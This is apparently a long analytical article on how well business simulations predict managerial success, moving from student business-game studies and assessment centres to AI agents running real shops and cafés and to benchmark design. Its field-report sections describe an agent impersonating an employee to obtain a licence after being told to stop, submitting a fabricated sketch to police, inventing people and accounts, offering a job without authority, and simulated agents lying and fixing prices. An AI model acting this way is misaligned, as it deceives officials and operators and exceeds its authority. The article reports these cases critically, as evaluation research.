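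The promotion result is the best-supported finding in these follow-ups because the sample is larger, few people dropped out, and the results for all seven rankings go in the same direction. The agreement among rankings is only limited evidence, though, because teammates who admire someone will probably also rate that person as influential and a good leader. The income results are less certain, since a correlation of 0.16 among 142 people falls just short of statistical significance.

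The finding is also about students' judgment of one another, and only indirectly about the game. Teammates had spent weeks together and may have known who had good grades, who had already accepted a job and whose family owned a business. Rankings from a group project without any simulation might have predicted promotions just as well. The companies' profits could have been a comparison, but the paper does not relate them to anyone's career.

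Wolfe and Roberts nevertheless concluded that students who do well economically in the game on their own, and as team members, later get higher salaries, larger pay rises and more promotions. Their 1983 paper found a significant link for salary but not for pay rises or promotions. Norris, who reviewed the journal version of that study in 1986, also described the game results as unrelated to pay rises or promotions.

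### Pay as a stand-in for running a firm well

All three studies relied on graduates' self-reports. Wolfe and Roberts checked how accurate such reports were by asking people each year for their current salary and the previous year's. The two figures for the same year correlated at 0.66, whereas accurate answers would have matched almost perfectly.

Random errors of this size lower a correlation only slightly. Standard test theory corrects for them by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of 0.66, which would raise the correlation between rankings and income from 0.22 to 0.27. Boasting is a greater worry, because someone who impresses teammates by exaggerating may also exaggerate their salary, and this would look like a successful prediction. The 1983 results are less vulnerable to this problem because a computer calculated the game score.

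Occupation also matters. In the 1992 study, accounting and information systems graduates started on higher salaries than marketing and management graduates and advanced more steadily in their early years. Business games involve a lot of accounting, so if accounting students read the reports more easily and then entered better-paid jobs, game results would correlate with salary even among people with identical management ability. Wolfe and Roberts acknowledge that they did not control for occupational differences or for the cost of living where graduates settled. Forty-one of the 1992 group also went on to further degrees, mostly in business or law, which temporarily held back their earnings and may have made some of the ablest look unsuccessful.

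Five years is also early in a career. The games put students in charge of a whole company, but their first jobs gave them little responsibility. Norris and Snyder suggested this as one reason they found no link between game performance and career success. In the 1992 study, a few graduates had reached middle management in medium-sized firms, and four ran their own small firms.

Those four are the only people in that study whose job resembled the task in the game, and nobody reported how their firms were doing. A graduate who joins a rich bank may earn twice as much as one who keeps a struggling family shop open, though the shopkeeper has made far more of the decisions a business game tests. In 1986, Norris proposed that researchers collect the results of the graduate's own department, such as its return on investment. Neither follow-up by Wolfe and Roberts did so, and no published follow-up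 has compared profit in a business game with the later profit of a firm the player ran. The nearest substitute is a 1976 study in which Wolfe found a correlation of 0.75 between managers' careers and their teams' game results, but those careers came before the game.

### Simulations built to select managers

Employers developed a procedure for picking managers, called the assessment centre, without waiting for business-game researchers to settle the question. American intelligence used an early version to select people during the Second World War, and the telephone company AT&T brought it into business in the 1950s.

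Russell and Kuhnert (1992), in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems*, describe the usual steps. Candidates, generally in small groups, go through several exercises that imitate parts of a manager's job. These include an in-basket, in which the candidate deals with a pile of letters and memos, and an interview. Trained observers write down what each candidate does, sort these observations under headings such as leadership or judgment, and rate the candidate on each. They then discuss the candidate until they agree on an overall rating.

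An exercise doesn't need to end in a profit or a loss. A candidate can get a high rating for a sensible plan even if it would have failed for reasons outside their control.

Psychologists have checked these ratings against later performance many times, mostly with working managers. Russell and Kuhnert reproduce the results of a meta-analysis from 1987, which pooled the available studies:

| Later outcome | Average correlation with centre rating | Studies | People |
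|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of job performance | 0.36 | 44 | 4,180 |
| Ratings of potential | 0.53 | 13 | 1,338 |
| Performance in training | 0.35 | 8 | 1,062 |
| Career progress | 0.36 | 33 | 4,907 |

There is far more evidence for assessment centres than for business games, but employers often saw the centres' ratings, which may have influenced the careers they were meant to predict. If a firm promotes the people its assessment centre recommends, the centre will appear to predict promotions even if its ratings are worthless. A manager who knows that someone did well there may also rate that person's potential more highly, which could be why the centres' ratings correlate most strongly with ratings of potential. The business game follow-ups largely avoid this problem because graduates' employers were unlikely to know who had won a game at university.

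### Why the estimates came down

The early averages also include a statistical correction that raises them. An employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired or promoted, and they usually differ less from one another than all the candidates did. This lowers the correlation. If the candidates' scores were *u* times as spread out as the scores of those chosen, the standard formula estimates the correlation among all candidates as

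*ru* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)).

With an observed correlation of 0.25 and *u* = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.375 ÷ 1.038, or 0.36. This increase of 0.11 is legitimate only if the spread actually shrank by a factor of 1.5.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that psychologists had routinely corrected their estimates too much. They concluded that selection methods are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than earlier reviews had claimed. For assessment centres, another meta-analysis had already lowered the estimated correlation with supervisors' ratings to between 0.24 and 0.32, though its researchers thought this might be slightly too low. Critics of the 2022 revision say it depends on too many subjective decisions about when to correct.

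The choice of data and corrections can affect the results more than the choice of test. Russell and Kuhnert's review includes two averages for how well mental ability tests predict managers' performance, 0.53 and 0.17. So it would be unfair to conclude that assessment centres predict better than the game because their early figure was 0.36 and the game's uncorrected figure was 0.25.

The two kinds of simulation seem to predict salary about equally well. A 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and colleagues, also in Russell and Kuhnert's table, gives an average correlation of 0.24 between centre ratings and wages, almost the same as the business game's, though results varied widely between studies. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* (Blair, Hoffman and Ladd, 2016) used records from a large utility company and found that centre ratings predicted salary growth over six years. The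 ratings added information beyond a mental ability test and a test in which candidates responded to filmed situations at work. This is a stronger result than any for business games, because the game's contribution beyond grades was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the observers are rating

Assessment centres predict moderately well, but psychologists still disagree about why. If a leadership rating measures leadership, as the centres' designers assumed, then leadership ratings from different exercises should agree better than ratings of different skills. This is part of the multitrait-multimethod test that Anderson and colleagues recommended for business games. Russell and Kuhnert describe many studies that found little sign of the expected pattern. When researchers looked for the separate skills behind a long list of ratings, they usually found only two to four, most often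 problem solving and dealing with people.

Assessment centres have mostly failed this test, though they still predict careers. The editorial *Assessment centers* summarises Dewberry's suggestion that employers might therefore stop scoring separate skills and keep only scores for each exercise or for the whole performance.

Assessment centres also differ in quality. A meta-analysis that Breil (2026) co-wrote found that differences between ratings reflect different things in different centres. Combining the ratings into an overall score reduced this variation only slightly. An employer therefore cannot conclude from an average correlation of 0.3 that its own centre works.

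A student game can be run the same way, with observers. *Validity of Multiple Ratings of Business Student Performance in a Management Simulation* compared ratings of management skills by assessors, fellow students and the students themselves, and found that the ratings did not agree well. If observers and teammates disagree about who managed well, at least one group is measuring something other than management skill. The rankings that predicted promotions in Tulsa came from teammates.

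### Scoring the pattern of decisions

Siegfried Streufert, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, tried to keep the focus on behaviour without using observers. In *Training for Cognitive Complexity*, a report for the US Army, Streufert, Pogash and Piasecki (1987) begin by asking why some executives rise quickly and then fail near the top. A five-year follow-up would have counted many of these executives as successes. They are often intelligent, motivated and experienced, but Streufert and colleagues thought they lacked the habit of considering a problem from several angles, combining those views into a strategy and changing it when the situation changed. They also needed to notice when an emergency left no time for strategy.

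The team first tried to measure this with a questionnaire but gave up after writing 253 questions. People cannot report how they think because they know only what they think. The team then turned to a computer simulation, which Streufert described in a 1988 journal article.

Participants take charge of a complex, changing situation and receive a stream of information about it. The simulation responds only partly to what they do, and the designers fix many of the events in advance. This makes it less realistic than a business game, but it prevents a bad early decision from leaving one player with a much harder task than another. The software scores the connections between decisions, not how much money the player ends up with.

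Suppose two players each build a road. Ann builds hers because she has just received a message that a bridge is down. Ben builds his so that he can send supplies along it three steps later, and then sends them. Streufert's software would record Ann's road as a response to information and Ben's as part of a strategy, whereas a list of actions would treat the two alike. Other scores cover planning, how quickly players respond to emergencies and how many different areas their strategies connect.

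Participants played two scenarios with different stories. Scores for how they made decisions mostly correlated at between 0.7 and 0.9 across the two, but scores for what they decided were not consistent. Teams' places in two plays of LAPTOP correlated at 0.44. The scenarios' higher correlations presumably come partly from the method, because a single session contains many decisions and no rivals whose mistakes can change the score. Because both scenarios ran on the same underlying program, the fair comparison is with LAPTOP rather than with the correlation of 0.135 between two different marketing games.

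Streufert and colleagues then compared the scores with participants' income and promotions, allowing for age, and found significant relationships for several measures. Later accounts of the simulation cite correlations above 0.60 with success at work, which would be far higher than the average for assessment centres.

That claim needs caution because, as with managers who play student games, the participants had their careers before they were scored, so the study did not forecast anything. The software also calculated many measures, numbered up to at least 33. If none of 33 measures was related to income, one or two would still be expected to pass the usual test of significance, and quoting the best of them would exaggerate the simulation's value. Following people tested at the start of their careers would answer both objections.

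### Behaviour or results

The studies allow a rough comparison of the two ways of scoring. In the table, a dash means that the source gives no figure.

| What was scored | Correlation with pay | With promotions or career progress | With supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit measures in a solo business game, 1983 | 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.20 | – |
| Teammates' rankings, 1992 | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.35 | – |
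| Assessment centres, 1984 average | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Assessment centres, 1987 average | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Ratings of behaviour have no clear advantage over simulation profit in predicting pay. They seem to predict promotions better, but this may be because promotions also depend on what other people think of a person. Someone who seems confident and capable to teammates or assessors will probably seem that way to a boss, and a profit figure doesn't measure that impression. Simulation profit might predict a real firm's profit better than ratings do, but there are no data on this.

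Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) tried to show in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* that the scoring of results can be improved. They had 158 employees from firms around Heidelberg run the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt business, for twelve simulated months, and asked the employees' supervisors to rate their real work. The ratings had a non-significant correlation of 0.15 with the total gain in the company's value, and a significant correlation of 0.19 with the number of months, excluding the first, in which the value rose.

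Danner and colleagues recommend counting months, partly because a few extreme results can distort a total. Their evidence that counting months predicts better is weak, since 0.15 and 0.19 are practically the same. Neither score had much connection with income (0.01 and 0.08), which gives some reason to doubt the salary result from Tulsa, although these employees ranged from shop assistants to senior managers.

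The two scores correlated at only 0.13, although they came from the same play of the same game. One player can gain a little every month, while another invests heavily, loses money for half the year and finishes far ahead. Anyone who judges players by the final balance is assuming that the second is the better manager.

To compare behaviour with results properly, researchers would have to score the same players on both and then follow their careers. Wolfe and Roberts came close in 1992, when they had both the teammates' rankings and the companies' results.

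Players can also exploit a behaviour score once they know how it is calculated. Streufert and colleagues gave one group practical hints on how to score highly in a second session, without explaining the theory. Its scores for strategic links between decisions rose significantly, but the breadth of its strategies did not. A group that also studied the theory improved on breadth by 83 percent. Streufert and colleagues took this as evidence that training can improve management, but they did not check whether anyone managed better at work afterwards. An employer who told candidates how the software counts strategic links would see many more links and learn less from each one. A developer who trained an AI agent on the same count would have the same problem.

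## AI agents running real shops

The student follow-ups did not compare profit in a game with profit in a real firm. That comparison is much easier to make with an AI agent, because a developer can have the same model run a simulated shop and a real one in the same month. Since 2025, Andon Labs has had agents run a vending business, a store, a café and several radio stations. The agents spend real money and deal with real customers, though people do the physical work and sometimes much more.

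### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the earliest of these businesses. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack.

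Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach the outside world, so the shop's supply side was partly simulated. The customers were real, but they worked for the company that built the model and tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought cubes that it then sold at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some goods away. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

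An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning it was promising to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which security blamed its behaviour on an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

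Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon because better tools and models could fix most of Claudius's failures.

### More tools, a manager and two more cities

The follow-up post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December and gives that prediction some support. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 took over as Claudius. The agent now had a customer database, a web browser, a display of what it had paid for each item, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still had to check with a person before each purchase. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

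Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was an instruction to research costs and delivery times before quoting, which made prices higher and waits longer. The agent followed the procedure, but people did a large part of a manager's job by diagnosing the problem and writing the procedure.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Cash was also unreliable with figures. One of its messages put the gap between a $15,000 target and revenue of $2,649.20 at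 $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

The customers' behavior had also changed, because Anthropic's staff were getting tired of pressing for deals. To find new people to challenge the agent, the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the old and the new setup in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the Journal's machine went bankrupt after the reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock. The office shop may therefore have recovered partly because its customers had stopped pressing for deals.

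### The San Francisco store

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

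Petersson showed the store's accounts in a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair. By 22 June it had made 512 sales worth $17,194, and its bank balance had dropped to $66,612, partly because of rent. Running the model had cost $15,744, or 92 percent of revenue, which left $1,450 for stock, rent and wages. By comparison, running Claude Opus 5.5 for a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 costs about 5 percent of the agent's final balance.

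In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, and by September the balance had fallen to about $60,000. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Luna would have lost marks under Teach's proposal to score students on their forecasts.

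It is also unclear how much of the managing Luna does. Felix Carson, a clerk, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it's "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. Carson sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because that would leave nobody watching the shop floor. In photographs of the floor, Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking Carson to pick it up. Carson still considers Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

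Luna's best-known decision depended heavily on people. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan reports that Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

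### The Stockholm café

Mona, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity, internet access and permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to PBS, and advertised for staff online.

Mona's ordering was much worse. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, it suggested using an oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and PBS reports that it bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

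The size of the loss depends on what is counted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café at first. By early June, according to Petersson's figures, the café had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken $9,000 in sales, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports a larger loss, taken from a screen in the café. Since 15 March, 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen to 18,486, a loss of roughly $26,000. Rent, wages and equipment presumably explain most of the difference. The smaller figure is a fairer measure of Mona's trading decisions, while the larger one shows whether the café could survive without Andon Labs.

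OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then replaced Gemini, and the café's trading result improved modestly. But Nextgov/FCW found that most of the menu was unavailable under the new model, which had not ordered any cinnamon buns. Buying less stock reduces waste but also leaves the café with less to sell. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days and token costs that equalled or exceeded revenue on many days.

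### Four radio stations

Andon Labs also set up four radio stations, including one run by Claude and one by Gemini. Petersson presented audience figures covering about 40 days in May and June 2026. Gemini's station briefly had nearly 70 percent of the listeners in early June, but Claude's finished with roughly 60 percent. Petersson could not say whether Claude's taste in music or its livelier contact with listeners attracted them.

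Claude's station was popular but not a sound business. It spent money almost as soon as it came in, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. Judging the stations by audience share could easily produce a different winner than judging them by the money they had left.

### Old failures and new ones

Many failures in the field resemble ones that researchers had already seen in simulation.

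| Failure | In simulation | In a real business |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting its own notes | E-Commerce Bench agents rarely used theirs | Luna lost track of its attendance policy |
| Overstocking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products while others sat in storage | Mona bought 3,000 gloves for a tiny café |
| Leaving prices alone | Half of 18 models changed prices fewer than three times a year | Claudius raised a price for high demand once, from $2.50 to $2.95 |
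| Inventing people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed imaginary executives | Claudius described a talk with an imaginary employee |
| Repeating mistakes | Most agents did not get better prices with experience | Claudius brought back its discounts within days |

The resemblance suggests that simulations can show how an agent is likely to go wrong, even if they cannot predict its profit. The mistakes may still have different causes. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's ordering on its limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text available to the model, Mona no longer took it into account. That would explain why it ordered more napkins, but not why it ordered eggs for a café that never had a stove.

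Customers who haggled caused trouble mainly in real shops, because the simulated shoppers in Vending-Bench buy according to a formula and cannot negotiate. At the café, a customer claimed to have a 99 percent discount and asked how to use it, and Gemini explained how the barista could apply it at the till. GPT-5.5 was much harder to fool, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the deal might have been a good investment. Nobody knows whether it would have made money, but a test that only counted how often an agent refused discounts would miss any sales it lost by refusing.

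Running a physical space caused other problems. Mona scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. It also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. In most simulations, an agent never has to consider whether anyone will be there to receive a delivery.

Most simulations also contain little law. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to make the offer. In Stockholm, Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours.

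Mona also acted deceptively. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that it posed as an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and did so again after being told to stop. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that its application to the Swedish police for outdoor seating included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Agents in simulations also lie to suppliers, but those lies harm no one. These cases are evidence that deception occurs in real businesses too, though they involve only one agent and do not show whether it believed the officials were real people.

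Reports on the real shops mention no price-fixing, which was common in Vending-Bench Arena. This is only weak evidence that the agents behaved better, because they had no AI-run competitor nearby to fix prices with.

### Turning a bad day into a repeatable test

Petersson calls the main difficulty with field tests the "N=1 problem". Agents may behave differently in a simulation, but a real situation happens only once, with only one model in charge. Andon Labs is trying to solve this by copying real situations into simulations.

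Its example comes from the Gemini radio station. In June a listener requested "Erika" and the station played it. Other listeners then pointed out that it had been a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, and the station apologised on air. Andon Labs later replayed the request 25 times to each of four models and counted how often each one played the song.

| Model | Share of 25 trials in which it played the song |
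|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | More than 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The replay can show how often a model fails, which the original event could not. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had been on air that day, the chance of something going wrong would have been close to even, and an observer who saw it refuse might have thought the model safe. Even 25 trials leave some doubt, because a model that would play the song one time in ten would still refuse 25 times in a row about 7 percent of the time.

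The choice of situations matters more than the number of trials. Andon Labs knew about this request because a Gemini station had mishandled it. Claude and GPT would presumably mishandle other requests, but nobody would have a record of those failures unless the models had been on air when the requests came in. A test built only from one model's worst moments will make that model look worse than its rivals. A fairer test would draw on the histories of all the models and include ordinary days.

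A replay is also better for testing a single decision than a year of business. If the live agent gave a customer a discount and the replayed one refuses, the record does not show whether that customer would have paid full price, complained or left. From then on, the test needs a simulated customer, who may not behave like a real one. Researchers can therefore use operating histories to estimate fairly well how often a model would accept a false discount claim, but not how much more a shop would have earned under another model.

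### Do higher-ranked models earn more in real shops?

Nobody has shown that an AI agent's results in a simulated business predict its results in a real shop. Profit levels plainly do not carry over. Claude Opus 4.7 made a large profit in Vending-Bench 2, but it was one of the models in charge while the San Francisco store lost a third of its money. That comparison is unfair to the model, because a simulated vending machine is a far easier business than a shop with rent and staff. Models could still rank in the same order in simulations and real shops, but the evidence on that is poor.

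| Business | Models in charge | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | Tools, instructions, locations, a second agent as boss, customers' interest in haggling |
| Café | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Opening publicity, set-up purchases, stock already on the shelves |
| Store | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | A new shop still finding its customers |
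| Radio | Several models at the same time | Listeners, music and publicity, with one station per model |

The office shop comes closest to showing that simulation scores predict real performance, since newer Claude models did better there and newer models generally score higher in simulation. But Anthropic also changed the shop's tools and rules, and the old model might have made money with those changes too.

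The store could in principle provide a sharper test of whether simulated scores predict real earnings. Petersson says that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench, so if the scores are predictive, the store should have done worse after the switch to Opus 4.8. But its published totals combine the results under all three models, and accounts differ on which model was running it. Petersson's charts list all three by June, while Stan describes Luna in August as built on Sonnet 4.6.

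Petersson warns that Gemini managed the café's opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand and attention. Gemini also paid for the first supplies, and GPT-5.5 would have inherited any leftover napkins and gloves. The replacement also biases the comparison between the two models, because Andon Labs removed Gemini after a bad spell. Bad spells are partly bad luck, so the next few weeks would probably have looked better under any model, including Gemini.

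Chance alone could hide a real difference in a business this small. If two equally good managers each ran the café for 30 days, with an average of eight purchases a day, each could expect 240 purchases. But if customers came independently, a gap of 43 purchases, or 18 percent, would not be unusual. Publicity, holidays and the weather would add more variation. And with only two models, their ranking at the café would match their ranking in the simulation half the time even if simulated scores did not predict real performance.

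The people around an agent also make its own contribution harder to measure, as teammates do in a business game. When Kajetan Grzelczak, the café's barista, pointed out that sandwiches were spoiling before they sold, Mona agreed to stop making them in advance, and any saving was credited to Mona. Carson improves Luna's results by ignoring some of its instructions. If operators step in more often for a weak agent than for a strong one, they also reduce the difference that the test is supposed to measure.

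No human manager ran a similar business alongside any of these for comparison. A competent person might also lose money in the first months of a new café, so the losses do not show how much worse the agents perform than people. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is better designed in one respect, because each model ran several real businesses. All of them lost money.

More cases may follow, because in September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run these businesses, so that other people can have an agent run a company. But if those owners choose their own models, the better-run companies may also pick the better models, and their accounts would not show whether the profit came from good management or from the model.

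## Designing a test of economic autonomy

Testing AI agents in real shops is slow and expensive, and the tests so far have involved only a few models, so simulations will remain the usual way to test economic autonomy. Nearly seventy years of research on business games can help designers build better simulations, as long as they separate findings about the games from findings about students.

### What carries over from students

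Agents play the same kind of game as students, so the games' weaknesses affect both. Scores vary from one play to the next, as Qwen3.7-Max's did over five very different years in E-Commerce Bench. A fixed final day rewards end-play, as GPT-6 Astra's coffee trades show. A player who does well under one market formula may also do badly under another, as EcoGym's three different rankings show.

Findings about the students themselves are less useful for testing AI agents. A student plays a game once or twice, but a developer can start a model from the same position hundreds of times. A model may also have read about the benchmark during training, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the published paper during a run. The five-year follow-ups of students' careers have no equivalent for a model, so the natural outcome to compare its test scores with is the profit of a real business that it runs.

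An agent's ability also depends on its software and instructions. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. The team first used simple software of its own, then moved Claude Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, coding tools made by the models' developers. Both agents then took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. The team suspects that this happened because the instructions were written for software engineering. Anderson and colleagues thought that students' success in games might depend more on motivation than on intellectual skill. An agent's motivation comes partly from the prompt, which the tester writes.

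One could object that the comparison with students is too loose, because language models may not have a managerial competence to measure. The students in business-game research were similar in age and education, and differed from one another in fairly stable ways. Language models come from a handful of companies, which replace them every few months, and one new sentence in the prompt can change how they trade.

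Test theory makes no assumptions about minds. It requires only that scores have a stable part and a part that changes from run to run, and agents' scores seem to fit. Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each in Business Arena and report a reliability of 0.944 for the ten-run averages. From that figure, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for a single run and 0.89 for an average of five. The models' rankings in separate sets of five runs correlated at 0.898, close to the five-run estimate. Both published figures come from the same runs in one market, so the match shows only that the agents' scores are consistent with the formula's assumptions.

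The objection does apply to the students' numbers. Correlations such as 0.44 between two plays of one game, or 0.25 between game results and salary, describe particular classes of students, so a designer who needs such figures for agents has to estimate them from agents.

### Self-support or superiority

Before choosing simulations, the designer has to decide what the result should show. Showing that an agent can support itself requires different evidence from showing that it is better than another agent.

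Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for self-support. Over some period, such as a week, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its running costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. The formula suits an agent that sells digital work, but for a shop it would also need to include stock, rent and wages. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and running costs together. The criticism fairly applies to Vending-Bench 2, where the business does not pay for the model that runs it.

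Covering costs on average is not enough, because an agent can go bankrupt in a bad month. Suppose its weekly surplus averages $50 with a standard deviation of $200, and it starts with $500. A standard approximation, which treats money as flowing continuously, gives the chance that it eventually runs out of money:

e^(−2 × 50 × 500 ÷ 200²) = e^(−1.25), or 29 percent.

With a reserve of $2,000, the chance drops to e^(−5), or less than 1 percent. Anyone who claims that an agent can support itself should therefore state how much money the agent started with.

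The two claims also need different degrees of fidelity. To show that an agent can support itself, a simulation has to get the amounts of money right. GPT-6 Sol made $13,928 in a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, 134 times the $104 that its model use cost. In the San Francisco store, running the model cost 92 percent of revenue, before any other expenses. A simulation only has to rank two agents correctly to show which is better, and it could do so even if everyone in its market earned ten times too much.

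### Eight businesses, three of them secret

Suppose a testing body wants to examine 12 agents and make both kinds of claim. It might use these eight simulations:

| Business | What it adds to the test | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Bargaining with suppliers and a year of routine | Yes |
| Cross-border wholesale shop | Rivals, tariffs and licences | Yes |
| Software subscription company | Research spending and hidden customer preferences | Yes |
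| Freelance work | Selling the agent's own labour | Yes |
| Coffee roaster | Trading on credit with other agents | Yes |
| Shop with debts and old stock | Rescuing a business instead of founding one | No |
| Cleaning company | Staff who fall ill, quarrel and leave | No |
| Holiday rentals | Long gaps between spending and income | No |

The first five resemble existing benchmarks. The last three would be new and would cover things those benchmarks leave out, such as staff and inherited problems. Anderson and colleagues point out that agreement between measures is stronger evidence when the measures differ more, which is a reason not to make all eight online shops.

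Keeping three simulations secret helps detect agents that have learned a particular market. If an agent beats the comparison players easily in the public simulations but not in the secret ones, familiarity with the public markets is a likely explanation. However, when the testing body runs a commercial model, the developer's servers process every message, so the developer could in principle reconstruct the secret market. The testing body should therefore replace the secret simulations regularly and publish the old ones.

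Each simulation should also come in several versions, with different customers, suppliers and events. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed for all their runs, and Pan and colleagues used one set of market conditions for their main ranking. Using a single market makes models easier to compare, but a strategy that happens to suit that market will look better than it is. Testing every agent on the same ten versions of each simulation would keep the comparison fair without basing it on one market.

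### How many runs

Playing each version once gives ten runs per simulation and 80 per agent. If each simulation has the single-run reliability of 0.63 from Business Arena, and half of the stable part carries over to other businesses, 80 runs of one simulation would have a reliability of only 0.50 as a measure of general business ability, while ten runs of each of the eight would have 0.88. The half is a guess, because nobody has measured it well.

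Five runs of each would do almost as well, at 0.87. The stronger reason to use ten runs is that bankruptcies may be rare. If an agent survives all *n* of its runs, its highest plausible failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all without bankruptcy | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 80 | 4% |

Three or five successful runs, the usual number in current benchmarks, are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave alone with a budget. Even the 4 percent figure applies only to this mixture of eight businesses. For any one of them, the testing body has only ten runs, so it cannot rule out a failure rate of 26 percent.

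If the other simulations cost about as much per run as Vending-Bench 2, 80 runs would cost from $8,320 for GPT-6 Sol to $64,800 for GPT-6 Astra. The testing body could save money by stopping early where the results are already clear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool called optstop that continues a test while uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. The stopping rule has to depend on precision and not on the result, because a developer that stops as soon as its own model is ahead will exaggerate the lead.

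### Players to compare with

The amount of money an agent makes means little unless we know what other players would have made in the same market. A random-strategy baseline is the easiest comparison to provide, as long as the testing body fixes the range of possible decisions before anyone plays.

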